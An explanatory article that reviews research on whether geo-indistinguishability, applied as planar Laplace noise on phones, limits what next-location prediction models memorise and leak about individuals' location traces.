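# Whether geo-indistinguishability can limit what trained models memorise of people's location traces

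## Location traces, the models trained on them, and what memorisation means

Geo-indistinguishability is a privacy guarantee for locations. A phone that applies it adds a random shift to its location before reporting it. Anyone who sees the report then has difficulty telling the true location from others nearby, though not from places across the city. Geo-indistinguishability is a form of differential privacy, a family of guarantees that limit how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. Geo-indistinguishability is naturally suited to a single request, such as a search for nearby restaurants.

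Companies also collect locations for months and train models on them to predict where people will go next. A trained model can retain details of one person's movements, and other people can sometimes extract them. If a phone blurs each location before a company trains on it, how much can someone still recover from the model?

A location record gives a user, a place and a time. A person's trace is all of their records in time order. Records come from satellite positioning, the antennas a phone connects to, or check-ins in an app, so the place may be a coordinate, a grid square, an antenna or a named café.

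### How few points identify a person

Removing names from location traces does little to protect the people in them. The best-known measurement, in *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), used fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people, with places recorded to the nearest antenna and times to the hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would keep about four-fifths of the uniqueness.

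Critics replied that such figures were high in large part because the datasets were small, since two people are more likely to share the same four points in a larger dataset. One critic, El Emam, put the share of unique people at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of data from a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, and two points 69%. Their statistical model extrapolates to 93% for four points among 60 million people. Assuming that people's traces are independent of one another, they could derive a lower bound of only 22% for four points, but 87% for five. They also checked El Emam's method against real data. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million,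 but the true share was about 70%.

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, found much the same in a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan. The publisher had replaced real coordinates and dates with relative ones, but the researchers recovered both. They identified the city as Nagoya from the pattern of population density, and worked out the dates from public holidays and a collapse in activity on the day Typhoon Hagibis made landfall. One point then singled out about 13% of users, and two points about 97%. The pair of home and work locations, without times, was unique for about 68% of users, and adding a third frequently visited place raised that to 91%.

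A trace that four points single out can be linked to a named person only by someone who has four accurate points about that person. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested such matching on a week of traces from 2.16 million mobile subscribers in Shanghai, using positions that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo. Seven existing re-identification methods all scored below 20% on a measure that rewards ranking the right trace near the top. The two sources disagreed about places and times, and the Weibo data held only about four positions per person. The 95% figure therefore measures how much identifying detail a trace contains, not how often an attacker would succeed.

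### What a next-location model takes in and returns

A next-location model uses the recent part of a person's location trace to predict the place they will visit next. Many such models recommend places to visit, and services such as Yelp and Google Maps have built recommenders of this kind into their products. *Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that takes as input a user identifier, a list of recently visited places and the time of each visit. The model scores every place it covers, which can be more than 4,000, and predicts the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the place each person visited next gets a high score.

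Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, liken predicting the next place in a trace to language modelling, with places as words and traces as sentences. In their basic definition, the model receives a sequence of places, without a user identifier, and returns the next one. One of the variants they test adds a learned representation of each user. Developers have good reason to include it, because different people can go to different places after the same sequence.

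The identifier also affects privacy, because anyone who can query the model and knows which identifier belongs to whom can ask about one person directly. This largely removes the matching problem that defeated the methods in Shanghai. Without an identifier, the attacker has to enter enough of a person's known movements to steer the prediction towards that person, though the uniqueness figures suggest that a few may suffice.

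### One commuter in the training data

Hanna, an invented commuter, lives in a flat on a quiet street, works in a hospital laundry six kilometres away, and on Thursday evenings goes to an addiction clinic before taking the tram home. Her phone records her location every half hour, and a company trains a next-location model on her trace and thousands of others.

A model that has learned the general pattern of people's movements will predict that someone leaving a residential district on a weekday morning is heading for a district with jobs. Hanna's records are one of many examples of that pattern. *Memorisation* is the retention of details of particular training records beyond the general pattern. In Hanna's case, the model might retain the address of her flat, the order of her stops on a Thursday, or the link between the flat and the laundry, which would let a person who knows one find the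 other. Kouam and colleagues measure each of these separately, since a model may retain a short stretch of a route without the rest.

Memorisation is different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, though people often confuse the two. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* that unintended memorisation begins early in training and occurs in models that show no sign of overfitting. Even if a company's model predicts new data well, it may still have memorised something about Hanna.

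Learning and memorising are fairly easy to tell apart in text. A language model does not need a stranger's phone number to do its task, so if it can reproduce one, it has retained something unnecessary. Hanna's clinic visits are different, because a model needs them to predict her Thursday evenings well. That prediction is convenient for Hanna, but it discloses private information if her employer sees it. Kouam and colleagues use the term "inliers" for such secrets, where the data that improve the model are also the data people want to keep private.

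This makes memorisation hard to measure. Kouam and colleagues compare the likelihood the model assigns to a training trace with the likelihoods it assigns to realistic alternatives from outside the training set. For whole traces, the alternatives come from other people who move in a similar way. If the model assigns a much higher likelihood to Hanna's trace than to those of commuters with the same habits but different addresses, it has probably retained something specific to her.

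*Extraction* means recovering all or part of a training record from the trained model. An attacker who knows Hanna's identifier and workplace could enter both, add the highest-scoring place to the input, and query again, repeating this until they recover her route for a whole evening. Cai and colleagues refine this attack by extending several candidate routes at each step and keeping the most likely. They also describe a simpler attack to find a person's most visited place, in which the attacker enters the person's identifier with many random locations and averages the scores.

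In *membership inference*, the attacker has a candidate, such as a particular trace of Hanna's or the pair "Hanna, clinic", and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. In the method that Cai and colleagues adapt, the attacker trains stand-in models, some with the candidate and some without, and checks which group's scores the real model's scores resemble. This requires a separate dataset of similar movements.

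A correct guess about Hanna doesn't have to come from memorisation. If most people on her street work near the hospital, a model that has never seen her records would predict that she does too. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, account for this by running the same attack on people outside the data and counting as leakage only the extra success on people inside it. In a well-known attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin, the attacker's guesses about patients' genetic markers were 22% more accurate than guesses from published population frequencies, but only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it.

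Francis and Wagner raise a related objection to a 2017 attack in which Xu and colleagues reported rebuilding people's movement traces, with 73% to 91% accuracy, from counts of phones per area and hour. Xu and colleagues also argued that an attacker who knew only a person's home and workplace could find the matching trace. But someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in one of those two places 75% of the time, so most of the reported accuracy could come from what the attacker already knew. Francis and Wagner could not obtain the data to confirm this, but a high accuracy figure for a whole trace should be reported with a baseline.

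### What an attacker wants, and who the attacker is

An attacker may want to know the exact place Hanna visited, such as her building, or the clinic rather than the gym next door. Another may need only the rough area, for instance to learn which district she sleeps in or that she crosses the city on Thursdays. A third may want to know whether the company trained on her records at all. A defence can work against one of these attackers and do nothing against another.

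The same attack can serve different aims. Extraction can reveal an exact place, or a rough area if it narrowly misses. Membership inference on a whole trace reveals presence, but on the pair "Hanna, clinic" it reveals an exact place, because a confirmed pair means she went there.

Of the three, the rough area can most often be inferred from general patterns without any memorisation, so comparison with people outside the data matters most there. Revealing it can still cause harm. The Japanese dataset divides the map into 500-metre squares, and Mishra and colleagues could still single out nearly everyone in it with two points. An attacker who reliably learns roughly where Hanna was at a few times may be able to pick her trace out of another dataset that contains the exact addresses.

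Learning that someone is in a dataset matters most when the dataset is itself revealing. The fact that Hanna is a customer of a national phone network reveals very little about her, but the fact that she uses an app for patients in recovery reveals much more. Francis and Wagner point out that the value of a membership test also depends on how many of the people tested are really members. Suppose a test catches every member and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If half of 2,000 people tested are members, 95% of the flags are correct. If only 1% are members, the test flags 20 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about one flag in six is correct. Francis and Wagner complain that almost all papers on membership inference assume an unrealistic share of members or leave out the figures needed to calculate how often a flag is correct.

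Cai and colleagues describe two plausible attackers. One is a customer with query access, such as an advertiser that pays to use a location service's model. The other is an insider at the company who still has the model after the retention period has ended and the company has deleted the training data. Deleting the data does not protect Hanna if the model has memorised her route, and Cai and colleagues note that the company may then breach data protection law such as the European Union's GDPR.

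The customer and the insider can both attack through ordinary queries, provided they see the scores for all places. The company can restrict the customer by returning only the top few places or capping the number of queries. An insider with a copy of the model faces neither restriction and may also be able to inspect the weights. A defence against both attackers therefore has to change the data or the training.

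### Randomised mechanisms, privacy units and post-processing

Defences of that kind use a *randomised mechanism*, a procedure whose output depends partly on chance. For example, a phone can add random noise to its position, or a training algorithm can add it to its updates. Different inputs can produce the same output, so an observer cannot be certain which input was used. A formal guarantee sets a lower limit on that uncertainty.

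Every such guarantee covers a particular *privacy unit*, the item it treats as one piece of data. Bouras and colleagues list four choices for movement data: a single location, a window of several locations, one complete trajectory, or everything from one user. Hanna's ten weeks of half-hourly records contain 3,360 entries, at least ten of which place her at the clinic. A guarantee for single records limits what any one entry can reveal, but the limit for all ten together is much weaker. A guarantee for everything from one user covers them all, but it requires more noise and makes the model less accurate. Two products can therefore both be labelled "differentially private" and protect quite different things. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance on assessing such claims.

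*Post-processing* is any computation on an output that a mechanism has protected. It cannot weaken the mechanism's guarantee as long as it does not use the original data. If Hanna's phone blurs each record and the company sees only the blurred ones, then training a model on them is post-processing, and so is every query an attacker later sends to that model.

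## Evidence that models reveal the places and routes they were trained on

To find this leakage, some researchers attack a trained model and count what they recover, while others measure how strongly a model has memorised each training trace. Both groups have mostly tested models without privacy protection, and their results show how much leakage a defence would have to prevent.

### Four attacks on recommenders of places

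Cai and colleagues attacked three recommenders they had trained on two sets of public check-ins from New York, one from Foursquare and one from Gowalla. After they removed rarely visited places and inactive users, the Foursquare data held 1,070 users and 4,556 places, and the Gowalla data held 1,419 users and 2,559 places. They split each user's check-ins into one-day trajectories averaging about four places. The most accurate recommender, GETNext, ranked the correct next place first in 34% of cases on Foursquare and 16% on Gowalla.

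Two of the four attacks were extraction attacks, one for a user's most visited place and the other for a route of four places from a known starting point. The other two were membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular user-place pair or a whole route was in the training data.

The attack on the most visited place needs only the user's identifier. It averages the model's scores over queries that combine the identifier with random places as the recent visits. Cai and colleagues used 50 queries, all with a midday timestamp. Averaging largely cancels the effect of the random places, which shift the scores differently in each query. The identifier's effect remains because it always shifts the scores towards the places that were most often the right answer for that user during training. In a trial with ten users, 32.5% of random queries returned the user's most visited place,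 although that place made up only 18.7% of those users' data.

The attack found the most visited place of about 30% of users when run against GETNext on the Foursquare data, which Cai and colleagues later used to test defences. They compare this with a 0.04% success rate for picking a place at random. That baseline is very low, because an attacker who knew nothing about a user could do better by guessing somewhere popular. But always guessing the same place would match the attack only if nearly a third of all users visited that place most. A user's most visited place in check-in data may be an office or a café rather than their home, since people choose when to check in.

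The attack on the most visited place worked best when the model had just converged, and became less effective as training continued and the model overfitted. The other three attacks kept improving. Cai and colleagues suggest that random queries draw out the general rules a model has learned, which overfitting weakens. A good recommender has to learn a user's most visited place, so a company cannot remove this leak just by avoiding overfitting.

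Routes were harder to extract than single places because the attacker had to get three unknown places right in a row. The attack succeeded far more often than random guessing, which would work about once in ten billion attempts, but it became less reliable as routes grew longer. About 1,000 queries are enough to extract a four-place route, so a query limit would have to be low to prevent this.

For membership inference, Cai and colleagues trained 64 stand-in models with the candidate in the training data and 64 without it. An attacker testing the pair "Hanna, clinic" does not know which places she visited beforehand. For each of ten times of day, the attack therefore tries ten random places and averages the clinic's score over them, then keeps the highest of the ten averages. Both membership attacks clearly beat guessing. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, which Francis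 and Wagner criticise as unrealistic. However, Cai and colleagues put most weight on how many members an attack identifies with few false alarms.

### Why the standard test for text does not fit

An extraction rate tells us what an attacker obtains, but not how strongly the model has retained each person's data. Kouam and colleagues set out to measure that for every trajectory in the training data. They started from *exposure*, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced for language models in 2019. A tester inserts a made-up secret, such as a random number, into the training text. After training, the tester ranks the secret by likelihood among all the values it could have taken, a set called R:

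exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

If the secret ranks first among 1,024 possible values, its exposure is 10. If it ranks 512th, its exposure is only 1.

Exposure therefore suits secrets that don't help predict anything else, but the sensitive data in location traces are useful for prediction. Random trajectories are also a poor comparison, because they would have Hanna crossing the city every half hour, all night. Any model that has learned that people sleep in one place would give them a low likelihood, so it would rank Hanna's real trajectory first even if it had never seen that trajectory.

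Exposure also gives a whole model one score, although each trajectory in the data belongs to a particular person. Kouam and colleagues tried the original method by inserting one artificial trajectory and ranking it against 10,000 random ones. The resulting score was a poor guide to how strongly models retained real trajectories. For one model it fell near the bottom of the range for real users, and for two others it was well above real users' scores.

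### Comparing people who move alike

Their alternative, a comparison with people who move alike, needs a *reference set* of unseen trajectories for each training trajectory. They cut traces into three-day trajectories with one place for every half hour. They then reduced each trajectory to its movements, subtracting each location from the next:

Δlᵢ = lᵢ − lᵢ₋₁

This keeps the timing, distance and direction of each movement but drops the places. Hanna's weekday becomes a night without movement, six kilometres in one direction in the morning, and six kilometres back later. Someone in another part of the city could have almost the same pattern.

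Kouam and colleagues sorted these patterns into 2,000 clusters. They trained the model on the most central trajectory of each cluster and used the others as its reference set. If a cluster was small, they added the most similar trajectories from neighbouring clusters, aiming for at least 100 references.

The resulting sets ranged from 100 to 144,891 trajectories, which creates another problem for exposure. Ranking first gives an exposure of 6.6 in the smallest set and 17.1 in the largest, even though the model has put the training trajectory at the top in both. Kouam and colleagues therefore added two measures. For a training trajectory T with reference set R(T):

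preference(T) = rank(T) / |R(T)|

magnitude(T) = L(T) − average L(T′) over all T′ in R(T)

L is the negative log-perplexity, a score that rises with the likelihood the model assigns to a trajectory. Preference is the trajectory's rank among its references, expressed as a fraction, and magnitude is the size of its advantage over them. If Hanna's trajectory ranks 20th against 1,000 references, its preference is 0.02, which suggests memorisation. If a model had retained nothing specific to its training trajectories, about 10% of them would have a preference below 0.1, and roughly half would have a positive magnitude.

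The same approach can test for narrower kinds of memorisation. Kouam and colleagues tested whether a model had linked a person's home to their workplace by using references with a similar home area and commuting distance. They tested for short stretches of a route by replacing a four-hour window with other material from the same person: the same hours on another day, the same places in a different order, or one place throughout.

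### How much the models retained

The audit covered three public datasets. The Shenzhen and Shanghai data come from phone antennas. The third, YJMob100K, is the gridded Japanese dataset that Mishra and colleagues traced to Nagoya. Kouam and colleagues obtained these results with an LSTM, a common type of neural network for sequences:

| Dataset | Places | Next place predicted correctly | Trajectories with positive magnitude | Trajectories with preference in the lowest tenth |
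|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 965 | 89.7% | 99.4% | 67% |
| Shanghai | 2,939 | 73.2% | 87.1% | 21.8% |
| YJMob100K | 30,785 | 18.2% | 99.95% | 88.9% |

All three datasets show more memorisation than chance would produce, although the preference result for Shanghai is much weaker than the others. Overfitting does not explain the results, because validation error was still falling along with training error.

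Memorisation looks strongest in YJMob100K, where people's movements vary most and the model predicts worst. Kouam and colleagues think the model learned few recurring patterns there and stored individual trajectories instead. The small training set may also have contributed, because its 2,000 trajectories are spread thinly over 30,785 squares. Many reference trajectories probably pass through squares that rarely or never appear in the training data. The model would give those trajectories a low likelihood, so the training trajectories would rank high by comparison. A company that trained on everyone's traces would have fewer such gaps, so 88.9% may overstate what its model would retain. This objection is weaker for Shenzhen, which has only 965 places to cover.

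The reference sets are also only approximately fair. The training trajectory is the most central one in its cluster, while some of its references come from other clusters, so the model might give it a higher likelihood even without having trained on it. A fairer test would score the same trajectory with a second model that had not trained on it, as Cai and colleagues do with their stand-in models.

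Kouam and colleagues found memorisation in all seven models they tested on the Shenzhen data, not only in the LSTM. The models' average preference ranged from 0.05 to 0.32. A model without memorisation would average about 0.5, and lower values indicate more memorisation. Even a simple statistical model that predicts the next place from the last two averaged 0.25. Graph-Flashback, a very small neural network that predicted the next place correctly only 32% of the time, had the lowest average, 0.05, so making a model smaller does not reliably protect the people in its data. Giving the LSTM 72 hours of history instead of 24 lowered its average preference from 0.10 to 0.07.

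The two studies' findings about accuracy can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the studies compared different things. Cai and colleagues compared whole models and found that more accurate recommenders generally leaked more. Kouam and colleagues compared trajectories within a model and found that it predicted less accurately on the reference sets of the trajectories it had memorised most.

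The LSTM retained some kinds of detail much more strongly than others. In the Shenzhen data, 80% of whole trajectories had a preference below 0.2, while preferences for pairs of home and workplace were spread more evenly. Preferences for four-hour stretches were mostly between 0.6 and 1, so the model usually gave the altered version a higher likelihood than the real one. This may be partly because one of the alterations keeps the person in the same place for four hours, which is easy to predict. Some real stretches still ranked very high, particularly in the morning and late evening, when people were commuting or going out after work. Kouam and colleagues found that this time pattern was weaker or absent in several other models.

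### Routine users and outliers

Within each of the three datasets, models memorised people with regular habits most. Kouam and colleagues divided the Shenzhen users into three groups. The most regular 9.5% had preferences concentrated below 0.1, indicating the strongest memorisation. The middle 65.3% showed moderate memorisation, and the 25.2% who explored most showed much less. Average preference was 0.01 to 0.02 for the least varied fifth of trajectories and 0.17 to 0.25 for the most varied fifth. The distance people travelled had no consistent effect.

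Repetition is the likely reason. If Hanna makes the same trip every morning, the model receives the same training example many times. Kouam and colleagues may have strengthened the effect when they prepared the data. They filled gaps at night and during working hours with each person's inferred home or workplace, which made the trajectories more regular than the original phone records.

Cai and colleagues found that their membership attacks worked best on outliers. A user-place pair was easier to detect if the place had few other visitors or few check-ins within a kilometre of it. A route was easier to detect if it crossed few others or if its user had made few check-ins.

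These findings are consistent because the tests compare different things. Membership inference depends on how much the model changes when one candidate is removed from the training data. If thousands of people pass through the central station, removing Hanna's visits changes the model very little. If hardly anyone else in the data goes to her clinic, her records supply most of the model's information about it, and removing them has a large effect. Preference compares different people's trajectories within a single model, so it reflects anything that makes a trajectory easier to learn, including repetition.

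The route extraction results of Cai and colleagues also suggest that routine makes users easier to attack. Users with fewer distinct places were more vulnerable, probably because the model had fewer plausible next steps. When the attack targeted the most visited place instead, they found no type of user who was especially exposed.

Hanna's regular commute makes her route easier to extract, and the rarity of the clinic makes "Hanna, clinic" easier to confirm. Kouam and colleagues expect strongly memorised trajectories to also be more vulnerable to membership inference, but they did not run that attack. Regular habits also weaken a defence that adds noise to each record, because an attacker can average many noisy reports of the same place.

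### From memorisation to extraction

A model can retain information that an attacker would struggle to extract. Kouam and colleagues used two simulated attacks to test the connection between retention and extraction. In one, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and uses the model to predict the rest. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the true continuation's rank among the candidates. In the other, the attacker knows where the person lives and tries to find their workplace by having the model extend a night at home into the five most likely commutes. The score is the average rank of the true workplace during working hours.

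In Shanghai, both attacks were more accurate for trajectories with higher magnitude. The connection, which the full version of the study describes as "not uniformly strong", was weaker in Shenzhen and YJMob100K, where the scores of strongly and weakly memorised trajectories overlapped. For workplaces, the two groups were sometimes almost indistinguishable.

Kouam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that memorised patterns are easy to extract, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The simulated attacks show that some trajectories are easier to recover than others, but even the easier ones may be impractical to recover. On the Shanghai data, the plotted scores for completing a trajectory reach about 400. Because the score is a logarithm, a trajectory that scored just 20 would have about 10²⁰ candidates ranked at or above the right one. The task is extremely hard because the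 attacker has to get every half hour right for at least two days. Cai and colleagues' 30% success rate is better evidence of a practical risk, because it counts places that the attack identified.

### Trajectory generators

Some models produce whole synthetic traces, which companies and researchers hope to share in place of real ones. Bouras and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on four of these generators, assuming the attacker had full access to the model's weights. They measured the probability that an attack would score a trajectory from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.70 for MoveSim and between 0.49 and 0.51 for LSTM-TrajGAN, DiffTraj and Diff-RNTraj.

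MoveSim had therefore retained some information about its training data. It was also the only one of the four models trained on GeoLife, a dataset of just 182 people, so the leak may be due as much to the data as to the model. The near-chance results for the other three are weak evidence that they don't leak, because Bouras and colleagues used one fairly simple attack per model, without the stand-in models that Cai and colleagues trained. They note that other attacks might succeed.

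LSTM-TrajGAN does leak in another way, because it creates each synthetic trajectory by altering a real one that the user feeds in. Its output can reveal those inputs even if the model has memorised nothing from training. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) tested for this leak by measuring how close a person's real trajectory was to the nearest synthetic one. Using location alone, they could tell with 88.3% accuracy whether a Foursquare trajectory had been among the inputs. Accuracy rose to 98.5% when they also compared other details, such as the type of place. An attacker who knew only a quarter of the person's visits still reached about 84%. They report only accuracy, so we cannot tell how often a positive result would be right if few of the people tested were in the data.

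They also repeated a test that LSTM-TrajGAN's developers had used as evidence of privacy. In the original test, a program trained on real trajectories matched 94% of real trajectories to the right user, but only 46% of the synthetic versions. When Cherigui and colleagues trained the program on synthetic trajectories instead, it matched 76% of the synthetic ones, so most of the apparent protection had come from testing an attacker that had not adapted to the defence.

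*WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a diffusion model, with a membership attack succeeding only 50% to 60% of the time. However, the classifier in that test was trained to distinguish real training samples from synthetic ones, so the test measures how realistic the synthetic data are. A generator that copied its training traces exactly would score 50% and appear perfectly private. Detecting memorisation would require comparing real traces in the training data with real traces outside it.

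### Language models

Developers have begun to adapt large language models to the same task. *Refine-POI* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a language model on check-ins converted into text so that it can recommend places. Kouam and colleagues left language models out of their audit because the mobility predictors they considered used such models without fine-tuning them on the traces. Their results therefore do not show how much a fine-tuned language model would retain.

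The closest evidence comes from other kinds of recommendation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, attacked recommenders built on T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA3, using data that included people's music, film and book choices. They used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, because stand-in models work less well at this scale. They then combined several signals from the resulting reference model, including its confidence and internal activations, and clearly outperformed attacks based on stand-in models. This suggests that a language model's size does not prevent membership inference, but a test on location traces is still needed to show how much of a person's route an attacker could recover.

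## Geo-indistinguishability and the noise that achieves it

Most of those attacks targeted models trained on exact locations. Geo-indistinguishability works earlier, on the phone, so we first need to establish how much a single shifted record still reveals.

### The definition

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, state the guarantee as a condition on a mechanism K, the random procedure that turns a true location into a reported one. For every pair of places x and x′, and every set Z of possible reports, K must satisfy:

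K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(ε_g · d(x, x′)) · K(x′)(Z)

Here K(x)(Z) is the probability that the report falls in Z when the person is really at x, and d(x, x′) is the straight-line distance between the two places. The privacy parameter ε_g sets how fast the protection weakens with distance, and a smaller value is stricter. The condition also holds with x and x′ swapped, so it limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions.

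Suppose ε_g is ln(4) per 200 metres and Hanna's phone reports a point in a park near the clinic. That report is at most 4 times as likely if she is at the clinic as if she were 200 metres from it. The limit rises to 16 times for a place 400 metres from the clinic and 64 times for one 600 metres away.

An exponent must be a pure number, so ε_g is measured in inverse units of distance. In the example, it is about 0.0069 per metre, or 6.9 per kilometre. Giving ε_g as "0.1" without a unit leaves the strength of protection unclear, because 0.1 per metre is a thousand times weaker than 0.1 per kilometre. Mishra and colleagues warn that ε_g is also not directly comparable with the ε of standard differential privacy, because that ε has no unit. In practice, people choose a radius r that matters to them and a privacy level ℓ for that radius, then set ε_g = ℓ/r.

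### Metric differential privacy

Geo-indistinguishability is one case of metric differential privacy, which *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) defines for any kind of secret. The exponent can be any distance that is zero between a secret and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never shortened by a detour. Standard differential privacy is another case, in which the secrets are whole databases and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of people whose data differ.

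Under the standard distance, any change to one person's entry counts the same, however large. A distance based on the values themselves can protect small changes strongly and large ones less, which often requires far less noise. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a social network that publishes the earliest registration date in a group of members. The possible dates span about 5,000 days. Hiding any change to one person's date requires noise on that scale, but hiding the date only to within five days requires about a thousandth as much.

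Standard differential privacy would make a report of a single person's location useless. Andrés and colleagues point out that no change in the location could have much effect on the report, so a phone in Paris would send much the same reports as one in London.

Researchers have since applied metric differential privacy to text, images and voice, sometimes under other names such as Lipschitz privacy. Location is still its most studied use, according to the survey *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (Hu, Nguyen and Rahimian, 2026) notes that this generalisation of differential privacy also keeps the post-processing property.

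### What an attacker can and cannot learn

Andrés and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to a limit on what an *informed attacker*, who already knows that the person is within a certain area, can learn from the report. Seeing the report changes the probability this attacker gives to any place in the area by at most a factor of e^(ε_g · D), where D is the greatest distance between two places in the area. If the area is small, the attacker learns very little more. This holds whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

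Suppose Hanna's employer knows that she is either at the clinic or at a gym 50 metres away, and considers both equally likely. One report from her phone can raise the probability of the clinic to at most 59%. If the employer was already 90% sure of the clinic, the report can raise that to about 93%. Hanna has hardly any privacy left in the second case, mostly because of what her employer knew before the report.

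The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who already knows that the user is at one of several places that are far apart. Andrés and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that a user is at an airport, but not which one. Any report accurate enough to be useful reveals the city, and therefore the airport. Similarly, someone who knows that Hanna attends one of the region's addiction clinics could tell which one from a single report if the clinics are several kilometres apart.

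This is deliberate, since a search for nearby restaurants has to reveal roughly where the user is. Geo-indistinguishability therefore hinders an attacker who wants Hanna's exact building but not one who only wants her district. It also doesn't hide that she uses the service, because her phone still sends a report. When Mishra and colleagues applied the noise to the Japanese phone data, with a radius of 1 km, the pattern of population density still identified the city as Nagoya.

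### Drawing planar Laplace noise

The standard way to achieve the guarantee is *planar Laplace noise*. For a person at x, the probability density of reporting the point z is:

D(x)(z) = (ε_g² / 2π) · e^(−ε_g · d(x, z))

The density is highest at the true location and falls by the same factor with each further metre. In the running example, it drops to a quarter of its value every 200 metres. The noise satisfies the definition because moving the true location from x to x′ changes its distance to any given report by at most d(x, x′), so the density at that report changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_g · d(x, x′)).

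Adding ordinary Laplace noise separately to the north–south and east–west coordinates would be simpler, but the limit would then depend on the sum of the distances along the two axes, which is up to 1.41 times the straight-line distance. Two places on a diagonal would therefore be easier to tell apart than the definition allows.

To draw a shift, the phone needs a direction and a length, and it can choose them independently. All directions are equally likely, so it picks an angle uniformly between 0 and 360 degrees. The probability that the length is at most r is:

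C(r) = 1 − (1 + ε_g r) · e^(−ε_g r)

The most likely length of the noise vector is 1/ε_g, or 144 metres in the example, even though the probability density is highest at the true location. Among rings of equal width, those further out cover more area, and up to 144 metres this outweighs the falling density.

To get a length with this distribution, the phone draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and finds the r for which C(r) = p. The solution is:

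r = −(1/ε_g) · (W₋₁((p − 1)/e) + 1)

W is the Lambert function, which returns the number w for which w · e^w equals its input. The inputs here each have two such numbers, and the branch W₋₁ returns the lower one, which gives a positive length. If p is 0.5, for example, the phone moves the location by 242 metres.

The phone then snaps the shifted point to the nearest point on a grid, because it can store coordinates only to a limited number of digits. With perfect arithmetic, this post-processing would not weaken the privacy guarantee. But real computers also round the angle. Far from the true location, points at adjacent angles are farther apart than the width of a grid square, so some grid points can never be reported from that location. An attacker who sees a report that is possible from x′ but impossible from x can rule out x.

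Andrés and colleagues repair this by drawing the noise with a slightly smaller parameter and limiting the distance over which the guarantee applies. The reduction in the parameter is negligible if the phone calculates with the usual 16 significant digits. With seven digits, a one-metre grid and a range of 100 km, their formula requires a reduction of about 0.04 per metre. That is nearly six times ε_g in the running example, so their method could not provide the guarantee.

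The final step is truncation. Planar Laplace noise can in principle move a point any distance, so the phone replaces a point outside a chosen region, such as the country, with the nearest grid point inside it. This keeps the guarantee because the region doesn't depend on where the person is. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017) point out in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* that limiting how far the report may lie from the true location would break the guarantee. If no report could be more than 500 metres off, each report would rule out every place more than 500 metres away. Users therefore have to accept that a report will occasionally be very far off.

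### What one report reveals in numbers

A planar Laplace shift averages 2/ε_g in length, or 288 metres in the running example. Andrés and colleagues calculate that 75% of reports fall within 390 metres of the true location, 95% within about 690 metres and 99.2% within 1 km.

For a single search, the phone can make up for most of this error. Someone who wants restaurants within 300 metres can request everything within 990 metres of the reported point and let the phone discard the rest. This covers the area they want at least 95% of the time, and in Paris it uses about 318 KB of extra data.

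The next table shows how well an attacker can use one such report to choose between two places that seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Distance between the places | Largest likelihood factor | Highest probability one place can reach | Average chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.41 | 59% | 55% |
| 200 m | 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 km | 1,024 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 km | about 10³⁰ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

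If the largest factor is f, the highest probability is f/(1 + f). An attacker reaches that probability only when the report falls on the line through the two places, but not between them. The best guess is always the place nearer to the report. The last column averages over all the reports that planar Laplace noise might produce.

Hanna's flat and her workplace are six kilometres apart, so one report is enough to tell them apart with near certainty. The clinic and the gym are hard to distinguish from one report. They can become easier to distinguish if her phone sends more reports from the same spot, because each one can add as much to the exponent as the first.

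### Choosing the parameter

An 80% probability at 200 metres is high for a guarantee meant to make nearby places indistinguishable. Oya and colleagues argue that researchers had adopted geo-indistinguishability without checking what their parameters meant. The privacy levels they found in the literature ranged from ln(1.4) to ln(10), with no agreement on what counts as strong protection. If an attacker starts with two equally likely places, the two ends of that range allow the probability of one place to rise to 58% and 91% respectively.

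Their remedy is to restate the guarantee as the attacker's minimum probability of error:

p_error ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(ε_g · d(x, x′)))

This is mathematically equivalent to the original definition but far easier to judge. It also lets a user choose ε_g by deciding on the highest acceptable probability P at a distance d and setting ε_g = ln(P/(1 − P))/d. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose much the same approach for standard differential privacy, where they say there is still no standard way to choose ε.

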